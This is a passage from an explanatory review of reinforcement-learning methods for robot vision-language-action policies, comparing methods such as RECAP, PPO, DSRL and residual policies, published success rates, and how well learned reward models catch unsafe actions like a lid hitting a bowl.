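Physical Intelligence also tried PPO on the same T-shirt and shorts data and got much lower throughput, but Humanoid chose PPO after testing several alternatives in simulation. These results are compatible because the two companies trained on different kinds of data. Physical Intelligence gave PPO a fixed set of recordings from other policies and had to restrict the updates severely to keep training stable, while Humanoid's robots collected new attempts throughout training. PPO seems better suited to tasks that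 take seconds and whose success can be checked automatically. RECAP makes more sense for a task like assembling a box, where an attempt can last ten minutes and a person has to judge it.

### A penalty for departing from the reference policy

RECAP stays near its reference policy because of how it uses the data. Other methods add an explicit penalty for departing from the reference. They maximise

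E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] − β E[D(π(· | o) ‖ π_ref(· | o))]

where E means the average over the new policy's attempts and β sets the strength of the penalty. D measures how different the two policies are. It is usually the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ π(a | o) log(π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o))

with the sum over all possible actions. D is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours actions that the reference rarely takes. The best policy under this penalty is

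π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) exp(A(o, a)/β)

Take the two grasps from the advantage example, worth +0.05 and −0.10, and suppose the reference policy chooses each half of the time.

| β | Share of the better grasp |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.02 | 99.9% |

A strong penalty (a large β) keeps the policy very close to the reference policy, while a weak one lets it follow the reward scores almost completely. A strong penalty gives some protection against a faulty reward model, because a movement that the reference policy almost never makes stays rare even if the model overrates it. But it also reduces the effect of a correct score for an unusual but better movement.

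The penalty measures how unusual an action is, not how dangerous it is. An odd but harmless grip on a cup gets the same penalty as an equally unusual swing towards a person's face. If the reference policy already knocks over soup bowls, the new policy can keep doing so without penalty.

Humanoid instead uses a frozen reference policy to check whether training is improving the robot. This is the original policy, kept unchanged and run in about 10% of the attempts during training. In one training run, the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so conditions must have become easier and training had not improved the policy.

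### Copying the useful parts of demonstrations

The exponential in the last formula can also weight training examples. *Advantage-weighted regression* trains a policy by imitation but weights each action by exp(A/β), so the policy mostly copies actions that turned out well. *ARM* (2026) points out that such methods usually need explicit rewards to train a value function, and that such rewards are hard to get from camera images in the real world.

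*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced *reward-aligned behaviour cloning* (RA-BC) for folding T-shirts. Instead, RA-BC takes its weights from a learned reward model, also called SARM. Elapsed time is a poor guide to progress, so SARM's progress labels are based on stages that people mark in each demonstration. Each stage counts for its average share of the time across all demonstrations. If picking up and flattening the shirt take 40% of the time on average, a flat shirt gets a progress label of 0.4 in every video. With labels based on elapsed time, it could get anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

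RA-BC measures how much SARM's progress score changes over one action chunk:

Δ = progress after the chunk − progress before it

The chunk gets a weight of 0 if Δ is negative and 1 if Δ is above a set threshold. In between, the weight is

w = (Δ − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of all the changes. With μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.01, a chunk that adds 0.01 gets a weight of 0.25 and one that adds 0.02 gets 0.5. Training then minimises the weighted average of the usual imitation loss.

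The method updates the whole policy without requiring the robot to practice. Chen, Yu and colleagues applied it to 200 hours of existing demonstrations of uneven quality. When they replaced the SARM reward model with ReWiND, successes at folding a crumpled shirt fell from 8 to 3 out of 12. This is useful evidence because a learned model supplied the scores, although 12 trials are few.

A policy trained by weighted imitation can combine the best parts of different demonstrations, but it has little basis for doing anything that no demonstrator did. Physical Intelligence objects that this method discards or gives less weight to much of the data, and in its own comparison, advantage-weighted regression produced a much slower policy than RECAP. *ARM* criticizes marking stages by hand and proposes learning from comparisons of relative progress instead.

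RA-BC could also remove cautious behaviour from the training data. If a demonstrator stops while someone moves their hand out of the way, or moves a bowl of soup aside before reaching for a plate, the progress score may stay flat or fall. RA-BC would then give those actions little or no weight, even though they prevent harm. SARM is also unlikely to detect rough handling, because Chen, Yu and colleagues excluded demonstrations with serious mistakes, such as hitting the table hard, from its training data.

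### Leaving the large policy alone

Retraining a whole VLA takes a lot of computing power. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites one VLA that needs up to 62.5 GB of memory on each graphics processor to train on eight examples at a time. Some methods therefore freeze the large policy and train a small network to influence it.

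*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) presents *diffusion steering via reinforcement learning* (DSRL), which changes the random numbers the robot's policy starts from. With flow matching, and with some versions of the related diffusion method, the same observation and starting numbers always produce the same movement. Some starting numbers might lead to the dry edge of the plate and others to the wet edge. DSRL trains a second, small policy to choose, for each scene, starting numbers that lead to higher rewards.

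DSRL needs relatively little practice. In tests on real robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues used about 40 attempts for putting a cube in a bowl, 80 for switching on a toaster and 100 to 150 for tasks with another arm, all with a simple success-or-failure reward. DSRL requires only control of the input noise and access to the resulting action, so it could also work on a company's private policy through an online connection. The original weights never change, so removing the small network restores the original behaviour exactly.

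DSRL can't teach the frozen policy a movement it is unable to produce. If the policy learned from very narrow data, all the starting numbers may lead to nearly the same movement, and Wagenmaker and colleagues can't tell in advance how much a given policy can improve. They argue that the actions stay within the range of the training data. Even if each action does, a robot that keeps choosing unusual ones can still end up in situations it rarely reached before.

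*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) adds that DSRL needs careful tuning and 2 to 10 extra networks to judge the choices, and that it fails when applied directly to the large action chunks of VLAs. To avoid this failure, DSRL repeats the same noise throughout a chunk, which is unlike the noise in the original training. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* proposes searching for a single set of starting noise values that works well and using it every time, with no extra network.

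Xiao and colleagues' method, *Probe, Learn, Distill* (PLD), changes the output of the frozen policy. A small *residual policy* sees the scene and the proposed action and adds a correction:

final action = proposed action + correction

PLD limits each part of the correction to between −ξ and ξ, where ξ is at most 1 and is adjusted on a schedule during training. Early on, when the corrections are mostly guesses, a small ξ keeps the robot near its original behaviour. Performance still drops before it improves. Xiao and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty for departing from the original policy so that a weak starting policy would not hold the corrections back.

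The residual policy starts with 50 successful attempts by the frozen policy for each task. Half of every training batch comes from these attempts and half from new practice, so there are always some successes to learn from. Once the residual policy is good enough, PLD produces demonstrations for the large policy. In each one, the frozen policy acts alone for a random number of steps before the residual policy takes over, so the demonstration shows how to recover from the situation the frozen policy reached. Demonstrations by the improved robot alone would be too smooth and too similar to cover such situations. The large policy then trains on the demonstrations by ordinary imitation. After that, the limit on corrections no longer applies, because there is only one policy again.

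The evidence on corrections is mixed. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that another residual method barely improved π0 on two simulated tasks, while DSRL improved it greatly. Xiao and colleagues reported excellent results with PLD, but their plots cover 250,000 steps of simulated practice per task, compared with about 10,000 for DSRL on one of Wagenmaker's tasks. Residual policies may therefore need more practice. The tasks and methods also differed, and each team got its best results with its own method.

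### Choosing the best of N

The last method leaves every policy unchanged. The VLA proposes N action chunks for the same situation, a scorer rates them, and the robot executes the highest-rated one. A reward model that scores video can't do this on its own because the movement hasn't happened yet, so the scorer has to predict, like the function Q that estimates the total reward after a particular action. *OGPO* (2026) describes a combination with DSRL in which Q picks the best of several proposals from the steering network.

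If one proposal in five is a good grip, the chance that eight independent proposals include at least one is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The robot uses a good grip only if the scorer ranks one highest. Choosing from N independent proposals makes any action at most N times as likely, so with N = 8, a movement that the policy proposes once in a thousand times happens at most eight times in a thousand. The same limit applies to a bad movement that the scorer scores too highly.

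This is a tighter limit than PPO offers, and developers can switch the selection off at any time. But selection takes computing time during the task. Humanoid's robots carry out only the first 200 milliseconds of each chunk before moving on to a new one, so proposals and scores would have to be ready five times a second. Selection also doesn't improve the underlying policy, so it can't help if the policy never proposes a good grip.

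### What practice costs

For methods that need new attempts, practice on real robots gives the most relevant data, because the policy trains with the same motors, cameras and objects it will use at work, but it also takes the most time. Humanoid's three tasks took about three, four and five days of robot time. On the four-day task, lifting totes, the average attempt took 22.9 seconds before training and 12.8 afterwards, so four days of nonstop practice would fit roughly 15,000 to 27,000 attempts. With RECAP, which reuses data, Physical Intelligence used only 300 attempts per cycle to improve T-shirt and shorts folding, and 960 per cycle for box assembly, 360 of them with human corrections. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that reusing data greatly reduces the number of new attempts needed.

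Practice takes human work as well as robot time. At Physical Intelligence, people have to label attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. A learned reward model would take over the labeling, but people would still have to do the rest. Practice also damages hardware, because the robot has to try new movements and some of them are bad. The company Humanoid describes collisions and large forces as routine, and puts much of its effort into preventing breakage. It plans to continue the same training at customers' sites, where it would treat every intervention by a supervisor as a failure the robot can learn from. The policy would then keep changing after its safety tests, and the robot might try new movements with people nearby.

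In a simulator, failed attempts break nothing and a developer can run as many simulations at once as the computers allow, but building the simulator takes work. Humanoid keeps virtual copies of its workstations, where its policies routinely reach 100% success, but says that accurately modeling grippers, objects and their contact across many tasks is still hard. A policy trained in simulation can learn to rely on friction or timing that the real robot doesn't have.

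A *learned world model* replaces the hand-built simulator with a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action. Nobody has to model the plates and the tub by hand, and the robot's mistakes still break nothing. But the network needs many recordings to train on, including failures, and generating video takes a lot of computing. Its prediction errors can also lead to wrong rewards. If the recordings rarely show a wet plate slipping, the predicted video may show the plate staying in the gripper when the real robot would drop it, and the reward model would correctly score that video as a success.

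## How much more reliable have robots become?

Robot arms trained with learned reward models have improved from succeeding in 5% to 20% of attempts to succeeding in 50% to 85%. The published success rates of 97% to 99% come from two companies, Physical Intelligence and Humanoid, that trained with human labels or a plain success signal instead. The two groups of results also differ in robots, tasks, starting policies and amount of practice, so the source of the reward is only one possible reason for the gap.

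### Practice scored by a learned reward model

In the cleanest comparison of reward sources, Lee and colleagues changed only who or what scored the robot's attempts from one run to the next. They started each run with the same policy on a WidowX, a small research arm with six joints, and trained it with DSRL (the method that steers a frozen policy through its starting noise). The tasks were moving a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and pulling open a drawer. Each run lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per attempt, so it included at least 86 attempts. Neither reward model had any extra training for these tasks.

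| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| A person | 15 of 20 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

Replacing the person with RoboReward doubled failures on both tasks, from 5 to 10 on one and from 2 to 4 on the other. Twenty trials are too few to measure that gap precisely, but the four rows rank in the same order on both tasks. The person scored each attempt only 0 or 1, while RoboReward used a scale from 1 to 5, so the person's advantage came from being right more often, not from giving more detail.

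Gemini gave full marks to an attempt that left a drawer shut, but practice using its scores still raised the arm's successes on the drawer task from 2 to 9. A reward model that makes glaring mistakes can therefore still be useful to a policy that almost always fails.

RoboReward also had the lower error of the two models on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, which fits the 0.83 correlation between reward accuracy and policy success in their simulated tasks. Accuracy was associated with about two-thirds of the variation in success (0.83² ≈ 0.69). That is a good reason to prefer the more accurate of two reward models, but it doesn't show how accurate a model has to be before a robot can reach 99%.

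Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues reduced people's role further. Robometer scored each attempt as it happened, and its success predictions determined when the attempt ended, so people only had to put the objects back. The robot, a Franka arm running π0, had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack on a cluttered table. The rack blocks the gripper if it comes in too low. After no more than 45 minutes of practice, the robot's success rate over 20 trials rose from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward 4B scoring the attempts instead, it reached 55%.

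They then tried a two-stage task in which the robot had to put a corn cob in a pot in the dish rack, then put the lid on. The robot moved on to the lid when Robometer predicted that the first stage had succeeded. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. According to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, RoboReward often gave the highest reward when the arm picked up the wrong object, and this reward ended the attempt early.

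This comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which wasn't meant for scoring unfinished attempts. The headline claim that Robometer did 2.5 times as well is also generous, because it averages the ratios from the two tasks. In total, robots succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts with Robometer and 15 of 40 with RoboReward, or about twice as often. Still, 85% after 45 minutes is impressive for a model that had not been trained on the scene. The same team reports a rise from 20% to 70% in another experiment that combined Robometer with a policy built on a learned world model.

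Robometer also helped when the robot did no new practice. The team trained policies for a small SO-101 arm, a type missing from Robometer's training data, using a fixed mixture of expert and sloppy demonstrations. Policies trained on Robometer's scores succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained on the better of two alternatives, RoboReward's scores and a plain success-or-failure reward. RoboReward did about as well as the plain reward, partly because it often gave high scores to sloppy attempts. In a further test, the team used Robometer to pick out useful clips from unlabelled recordings. A policy that imitated those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often as one that imitated clips chosen by the best competing method.

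Ratios like these are hard to convert into success rates without knowing how often the alternative succeeds. A policy that succeeds 2.4 times as often would succeed 96% of the time if the alternative's rate is 40%, but 24% of the time if that rate is 10%. For the offline test, the team tried three settings for each type of reward and reported the best saved policy, which tends to inflate the results for every method.

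A simulated experiment by the same team suggests that per-frame scores mainly speed up training. The team chose two tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, on which a policy trained with a plain success reward eventually succeeds nearly 100% of the time. With rewards from a version of Robometer trained only on simulated data, policies reached that level with between a quarter and a half of the practice. The plain reward's high success rate left the learned reward little room to improve the final result on these tasks.

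The T-shirt folding in SARM, by Chen, Yu and colleagues, is the hardest task here for which a learned reward model supplied the scores. The policy, trained without any practice on a robot, folded a crumpled shirt in 8 of 12 attempts. It is still far too unreliable to run unattended.

### Practice scored by people

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on longer jobs. Human raters judged several aspects of each attempt's quality, and the company combined their judgements into a single label of success or failure. It reports success rates and *throughput*, the number of successes per hour, which rises if the robot fails less or works faster. The baseline in the table below had already learned from demonstrations and from an earlier round of reward-based training on existing recordings, so the last column shows the effect of the robot's own practice plus any human corrections.

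| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Of these, with human corrections | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 600 | 0 | Throughput up 50%, success 90% or higher |
| Fold mixed laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 737 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 843 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success 90% or higher |
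| Assemble a packaging box | 600 s | 1,920 | 720 | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Only the T-shirt result isolates the effect of practice with success labels. People took over in about half of the espresso attempts, so some of the espresso improvement came from expert corrections. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first cycle of practice and doubled only after the second. Most of the remaining failures across the stages of box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time.

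The company's highest success rate is 97%, on a version of the laundry task designed to test whether RECAP can remove a specific mistake. The robot folds a single orange T-shirt that always starts flat on the table, in a position that often led the baseline to fold it wrongly. An attempt counts as a success only if the collar ends up centred and facing up. According to the paper's main text, RECAP learned this from two cycles of 600 attempts, without any human corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 attempts without corrections and 658 with them for this experiment. The result is decent evidence that RECAP can fix a known fault, but until this discrepancy is explained, it is poor evidence that RECAP can do so without human help.

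Physical Intelligence also ran its robots for hours at a time. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours nonstop, and others assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs show that the system can keep working for much longer than the minute that many robot demonstrations last. But the company doesn't say how many of the drinks went wrong. If every attempt took the full 200 seconds, 13 hours would allow 234 attempts, and a 90% success rate would mean about 23 failures.

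### Days of practice with a plain success signal

Humanoid reports the highest success rates. Its robots practised for days, and their training used a success signal, small penalties for errors, and a value function learned alongside the policy.

| Task | Robot time | Success rate | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand a bottle to a person | About 3 days | 80% to 98% | Up 85% |
| Lift a tote with both arms | About 4 days | 77.6% to 98.9% | 122 to 279 per hour |
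| Move steel rings to a conveyor | About 5 days | Not reported for the whole task | 291 to 412 per hour |

Failures fell tenfold for the bottles and about twentyfold for the totes, but most of the gain in throughput came from speed. The average tote attempt shortened from 22.9 seconds to 12.8, which alone would raise throughput by a factor of 1.79. The higher success rate contributes a further factor of 1.27, and their product is 2.28, almost exactly the reported increase. Warehouses pay for throughput, but it is a poor measure of reliability because faster attempts also raise it.

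The robot's reliability in the ring task depends on what counts as an attempt. After training, its success rate per grasp rose from 60% to 67%, so it still missed a third of its grasps. When it missed, it tried again, and Humanoid saw no case in its tests where a person had to step in. A customer would care mostly about how often a person has to step in, but one handling fragile items such as eggs would care about the success rate per grasp.

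To get the extra speed, Humanoid made the robot carry out its planned movements faster than in the demonstrations, then relied on practice to restore its performance. In one run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 at 1.25 times the original speed and then recovered. When Humanoid raised the speed to 1.5 times the original, the reward dropped and recovered again. Going straight to 1.5 times caused a collapse that, in the company's view, practice could not reliably undo.

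Some of the improvement carried over to things the robot hadn't practised. Training on water bottles alone raised throughput by 40% on snack cans and by 13% on small soft bags. The robot also still used a particular arm when told to, although it had not practised that. For the rings, practising only the picking stage sped up the entire job. The robot therefore needs less real-world practice than it would if every object and stage required its own run.

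Humanoid says it has "line of sight" to 99.9%. Getting there would take another twentyfold cut in failures from 98%, or an elevenfold cut from 98.9%. The company argues that more robot time should close the gap, because the real robot's learning curve has so far followed the curve from simulation, which goes on to reach 100%. That is plausible for common failures, which happen often enough for the policy to learn from them. It is less convincing for rare ones, because a simulator contains only the problems that somebody built into it, and a real robot may encounter a tote with a cracked handle only once a month.

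### Does the source of the reward explain the gap?

Grouped by the source of the reward, the results show a fairly clear pattern in final success rates but a much weaker one in how much failures decreased.

| Source of the reward | Task | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | Monkey onto towel | 95% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| RoboReward 8B | Open drawer | 90% | 20% | 4.5 times |
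| Robometer | Bowl out of rack | 80% | 15% | 5.3 times |
| Robometer | Corn in pot, lid on | 80% | 30% | 2.7 times |
| A person | Monkey onto towel | 95% | 25% | 3.8 times |
| A person | Open drawer | 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| Human raters | Mixed laundry, espresso | Shown only in charts | Shown only in charts | About 2 times |
| Success signal, detector not stated | Bottle handover | 20% | 2% | 10 times |
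| Success signal, detector not stated | Tote lifting | 22.4% | 1.1% | 20 times |

No robot in these trials exceeded 85% with a learned reward model, and every figure above 90% came from human labels or a plain success signal. The best reliability figures therefore don't seem to depend on learned reward models, though Humanoid, which describes its check for ring picking as automated, doesn't say who or what decided whether a bottle or tote attempt had succeeded.

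Other differences between the experiments could explain the lower success rates with learned reward models. Humanoid's policies began at around 80% and then practised for days, while the π0 policy with Robometer began at 20% and practised for less than an hour. Humanoid and Physical Intelligence also retrained the whole policy, whereas the DSRL experiments left it frozen and could only choose among movements it could already produce. Robometer's best result was a larger proportional drop in failures than the halving Physical Intelligence achieved with human raters.

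Both groups train a value function, but they differ in whether its targets come from actual outcomes or from another network's estimates of them. In the RoboReward and Robometer experiments, DSRL's value function learned from the reward model's scores.

Only the WidowX experiment held everything but the scoring fixed, and its arm failed twice as often when the learned model did the scoring as when a person did. Better scoring alone wouldn't have made the arm reliable, because it still failed 25% and 10% of the time with a person scoring.

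Errors in learned scores are also likely to matter more as a robot improves, because false failures make up a larger share of all recorded failures. Suppose a reward model catches every real failure but also marks 5% of successful attempts as failures. If the robot succeeds 20% of the time, 1,000 attempts contain 800 real failures and 10 false ones, so the errors hardly matter. If it succeeds 98% of the time, there are 20 real failures and 49 false ones, so most of the attempts that training treats as failures are successes. Random errors of this kind mainly mean that the robot needs more practice. Systematic errors are worse because they can teach it the wrong behavior. For example, if the model fails attempts in which the gripper hides a bottle from the camera, the policy learns to avoid a good grip.

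I suspect learned reward models are better suited to getting a policy from poor to decent, and checked outcomes to gaining the last few percent. None of these teams tested this. A test would take a policy that already succeeds 98% of the time and continue training it with a learned reward model.

### Results from outside the original teams

Physical Intelligence and Humanoid each tested their own robots, and there seems to be no independent replication of either set of results. The text of Humanoid's account gives no trial counts, but a success rate of 98.9% requires at least 87 trials, since one failure in fewer trials would round to a lower figure. Humanoid does measure every gain against its frozen reference policy.

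RoboReward had something like an outside test when Robometer's developers compared their own model with it. It helped on the bowl task but not on the corn task, a weaker result than in its own developers' trials. The test used the smaller of the two RoboReward models for a job it wasn't built to do, so the result is better evidence of the limits of plugging a reward model into a new system than of RoboReward's quality.

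*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an outside test of RECAP. It adapted the method to a Unitree G1 humanoid restocking bags of chips on a supermarket shelf, with Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, a VLA, as the policy. The training followed RECAP closely, including labelling about 40% of actions as good.

Sala Sisó and colleagues found that training on the robot's own experience made it more robust at first, but over repeated cycles its performance began to decline as its own attempts came to dominate the training data. This happened even though they restarted each cycle from the original checkpoint, as Physical Intelligence does to avoid drift, so restarting doesn't seem to fully prevent the problem. Physical Intelligence reports only two cycles for its T-shirt and box tasks, which may be too few for the decline to appear.

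The adaptation also skipped RECAP's large-scale pre-training, froze the network that processes images while training the value function, and ran on a single GPU. The decline might come from these shortcuts rather than from RECAP itself.

Sala Sisó and colleagues attribute much of their robot's success to ordinary engineering. They recorded demonstrations at the same rate as the robot acts, cut hesitations out of the recordings, drew a green box around the empty shelf space in the camera image, and limited the hand to two commands, open and close. A policy fine-tuned without these steps failed at the task. A company that sees its success rate jump after adding reward-guided training should therefore check what else changed at the same time.

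### What the success rates leave out

None of the success rates above is reported with a rate of harm. Physical Intelligence comes closest on the espresso task, where an attempt fails if the robot drops the portafilter (the metal handle that holds the coffee) or spills the coffee. But spilling hot coffee counts the same as taking too long to make the drink, such as 201 seconds. The failure rate could therefore halve without any reduction in spills, because the robot may only have become faster.

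Humanoid doesn't report how often its finished policies still trigger the force stop. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues mention that practice with Robometer taught the arm to avoid collisions that π0 tends to cause. That would be a safety improvement, but they don't give collision counts from before and after the practice to show how large it was.

The omission matters most for Humanoid's bottle handover, because a person stands within reach of the robot on every attempt. Each attempt ends when the person takes the bottle. If the arm bumps the person's hand on the way, too lightly to trigger the stop, the attempt still counts towards the 98%.

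## Do reward models notice unsafe behaviour?

Reward models often miss unsafe behaviour, especially when the robot is still making progress on its task. If an arm knocks over the shelf it is filling with books, some models lower their scores because the books are no longer in place. But if a lid hits a bowl on its way to the table, the scores may keep rising. There is no good estimate of how often reward models miss unsafe behaviour, because the main tests don't count harm separately from failure.

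### People and models judge the same attempts

The most direct evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who compared three reward models with human evaluators. They trained ReWiND on the demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment, ran GVL with GPT-5, and gave Robo-Dopamine 8B its usual picture of the finished task. The robot attempts came from RoboArena, where an evaluator chooses an instruction and several policies attempt it from similar starting positions. Without knowing which policy is which, the evaluator scores every attempt, picks one pair, and writes down which was better and why. The reasons include unstable grasps, poor placement and unsafe contact.

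The evaluators gave one score per attempt and the models gave one per frame, so Tian and colleagues added up each model's frame scores. They then took pairs of attempts at the same task and checked whether the attempt with the higher total was also the one the evaluator had scored higher. The overall agreement is

A = 1 − (Σ |P_c| D_c) / (Σ |P_c|)

where P_c is the set of pairs for task c that the evaluator scored differently, |P_c| is the number of those pairs, and D_c is the share that the model puts in the wrong order. Three attempts with human scores of 90, 60 and 20 make three pairs. A model that swaps only the top two gets two pairs out of three right. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

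| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Agreement with evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 427 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | 98 | Low to mid 0.6s |
| Using a tool | 47 | 0.52 to 0.62 |

The other 151 tasks involved pushing, opening or stacking things. Agreement fell fairly steadily as the tasks got harder to judge, but the figures for tool use are imprecise. If the 47 tool-use tasks supplied 100 independent pairs, random choices would score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, so some of the models may have done no better than chance on them.

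Adding up frame scores can also make an accurate model look bad. Suppose one arm puts three of four dishes in the tub almost at once and then stalls, while another works steadily and clears all four. Over five frames, the correct progress scores for the first arm would all be 0.75, for a total of 3.75. For the second, they would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for a total of 2.5. The failure would therefore rank above the success even though every score was correct. Some of the disagreement may come from adding up the scores rather than from errors in them.

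The evaluators' scores also mix reliability with safety. An attempt might get 40 because the robot ran out of time or because it hit something. The low agreement on tool use shows that the models miss much of what people care about, but not how much of that involves harm. The only evidence on harm comes from a few individual videos.

### The lid and the nuts

In Tian and colleagues' video of their own robot, the lid hits the bowl, and all three models gave the attempt high scores. In a RoboArena attempt, a robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate and spilled some beside it. The scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

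GVL's prompt already included safety instructions. It described the model as a "safety-aware evaluator", specified low scores when the robot approached undesired actions, and allowed a score of 0 for a clear safety violation. But it also presented the frames in random order and required an independent judgement of each one. That makes a collision hard to detect, because a still image of a lid beside a bowl can look the same whether the lid is passing the bowl or hitting it.

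The lid is the more worrying case. Nuts that land beside the plate haven't reached it, so a good progress model should at least stop raising its score. The lid reached the table despite the collision, which counted against the robot only because the instruction mentioned the bowl. Most instructions, such as "clear the table", don't list the things a robot shouldn't hit.

### Why the scores keep rising

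Tian and colleagues mostly blame training data that consist largely of successes. In such data, a lid moving towards the table nearly always means the task is going well, and almost nothing gets broken. Artificial failures, such as successful videos played backwards, only partly fill the gap. Liang and colleagues point out that a real drop happens forwards in time. A rewound success also never shows a plate hitting somebody's glass.

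Progress labels based on elapsed time make reward models worse at detecting unsafe behaviour. If a demonstrator bumps a bowl halfway through a successful demonstration, that frame is labelled 0.5 and the next one slightly higher, so the model learns to score the bump as progress.

RoboReward's grades and Robo-Dopamine's goal picture describe only the final state, so they can also miss unsafe behaviour earlier in the task. The last frame may not show that a bowl rocked before settling, or that the arm hit a person's hand before they pulled it away.

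*Value-order correlation*, one of the most common tests of reward models, hides all of these problems. It compares a model's outputs with elapsed time, so a model that only tracked time would get a perfect score. Suppose a lid hits a bowl in the fourth of five frames but still ends up on the table, so the recording counts as a success. A model whose output keeps rising through the collision, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, gets a perfect correlation of 1. A model whose output drops at the collision, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, gets a rank correlation of −0.1, so a developer using this test would choose the first model.

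The public OpenGVL leaderboard ranks models by value-order correlation, and Lee and colleagues note that it uses only successful demonstrations of six tasks. The measure is still useful for checking that a model can follow a task at all. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether a model can tell which of two moments shows more progress, which is closer to what a robot needs. Robo-Dopamine was right 83% of the time on real-world recordings. Its agreement with people on tool use was far lower, so a model can recognise progress well and still judge poorly whether a person would accept the attempt.

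### Showing a model what failure looks like

Tian and colleagues then tested whether examples of failure would help. They used GVL because they could add the examples to its prompt without retraining anything, and they tried three kinds:

- **Written descriptions.** A language model summarised the evaluators' comments on each task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not letting go. This barely helped.
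- **Descriptions with videos of real failures.** Accuracy rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick and place, where failures are easy to see. It didn't improve on the hardest ones.
- **Descriptions, videos and a score for every moment.** Accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one attempt the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at the drop only after it had seen examples of this kind.

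GVL, rather than people, produced the moment-by-moment scores. For each pair of attempts that an evaluator had compared, GVL scored both attempts ten times, with some randomness. Tian and colleagues kept a set of scores that ranked the two attempts as the evaluator had, and used the worse attempt's scores as the example. This gave every frame a usable, if imperfect, label from a single human comparison.

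The gains are encouraging for so little data, but they probably overstate what would happen in a new workplace, because the examples showed how robots had failed at the same tasks on which GVL was then tested. A robot in a kitchen will eventually fail in a way that nobody has recorded. The comparisons would also still be far from reliable. Adding ten percentage points to the highest of the three models' scores on tool use gives only 0.72, so more than one comparison in four would be wrong.

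Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, got larger gains by retraining a model on one policy's own failures. They ran the policy several times from the same starting position and paired frames from its successes with frames from its failures. This needs only a success-or-failure label for each attempt. Their model chose the better frame 93.6% of the time on eight simulated kitchen tasks. A version trained only on successes scored 88.6% overall, but its accuracy in telling successes from failures was 26% lower. The overall drop was smaller because that score also included pairs of frames from the same successful attempt, which a model can order without having learned to recognise failure.

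### Later models that trained on more failures

Tian and colleagues didn't test RoboReward or Robometer, which both learned from more failures than the three models in their study. Liang and colleagues later tested both on RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on real robots. People marked the moments when a robot completed, lost or reversed part of a task, so the correct score can go down as well as up.

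The test looks at each one-second step in which the correct score changes and checks whether the model's score moves the same way. For falls, *recall* is the share of real falls that the model detects, and *precision* is the share of the falls it reports that are real. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1.

| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ for final scores | F1 for falls |
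|---|---|---|---|
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.389 | 0.263 | 0.211 |

Robometer detected 26% of the falls, and only 18% of the falls it reported were real. RoboReward 4B detected 4%, mostly because its five grades are too coarse to register small changes. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that saw each video's frames in order, also missed about three-quarters of the falls, but 74% of the falls it reported were real. Newer and larger models are clearly better at ranking finished attempts, but none of them reliably detects the moment when an attempt goes wrong.

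The models did better when the robot visibly undid its own work. In one video, the robot knocks over a bookshelf after 19.6 seconds, and the correct score drops to zero. Of the nine models whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted, five lowered their scores, while two ended with higher scores than before the shelf fell. Across the benchmark, Robometer detected more than half of the cases in which a robot lost progress.

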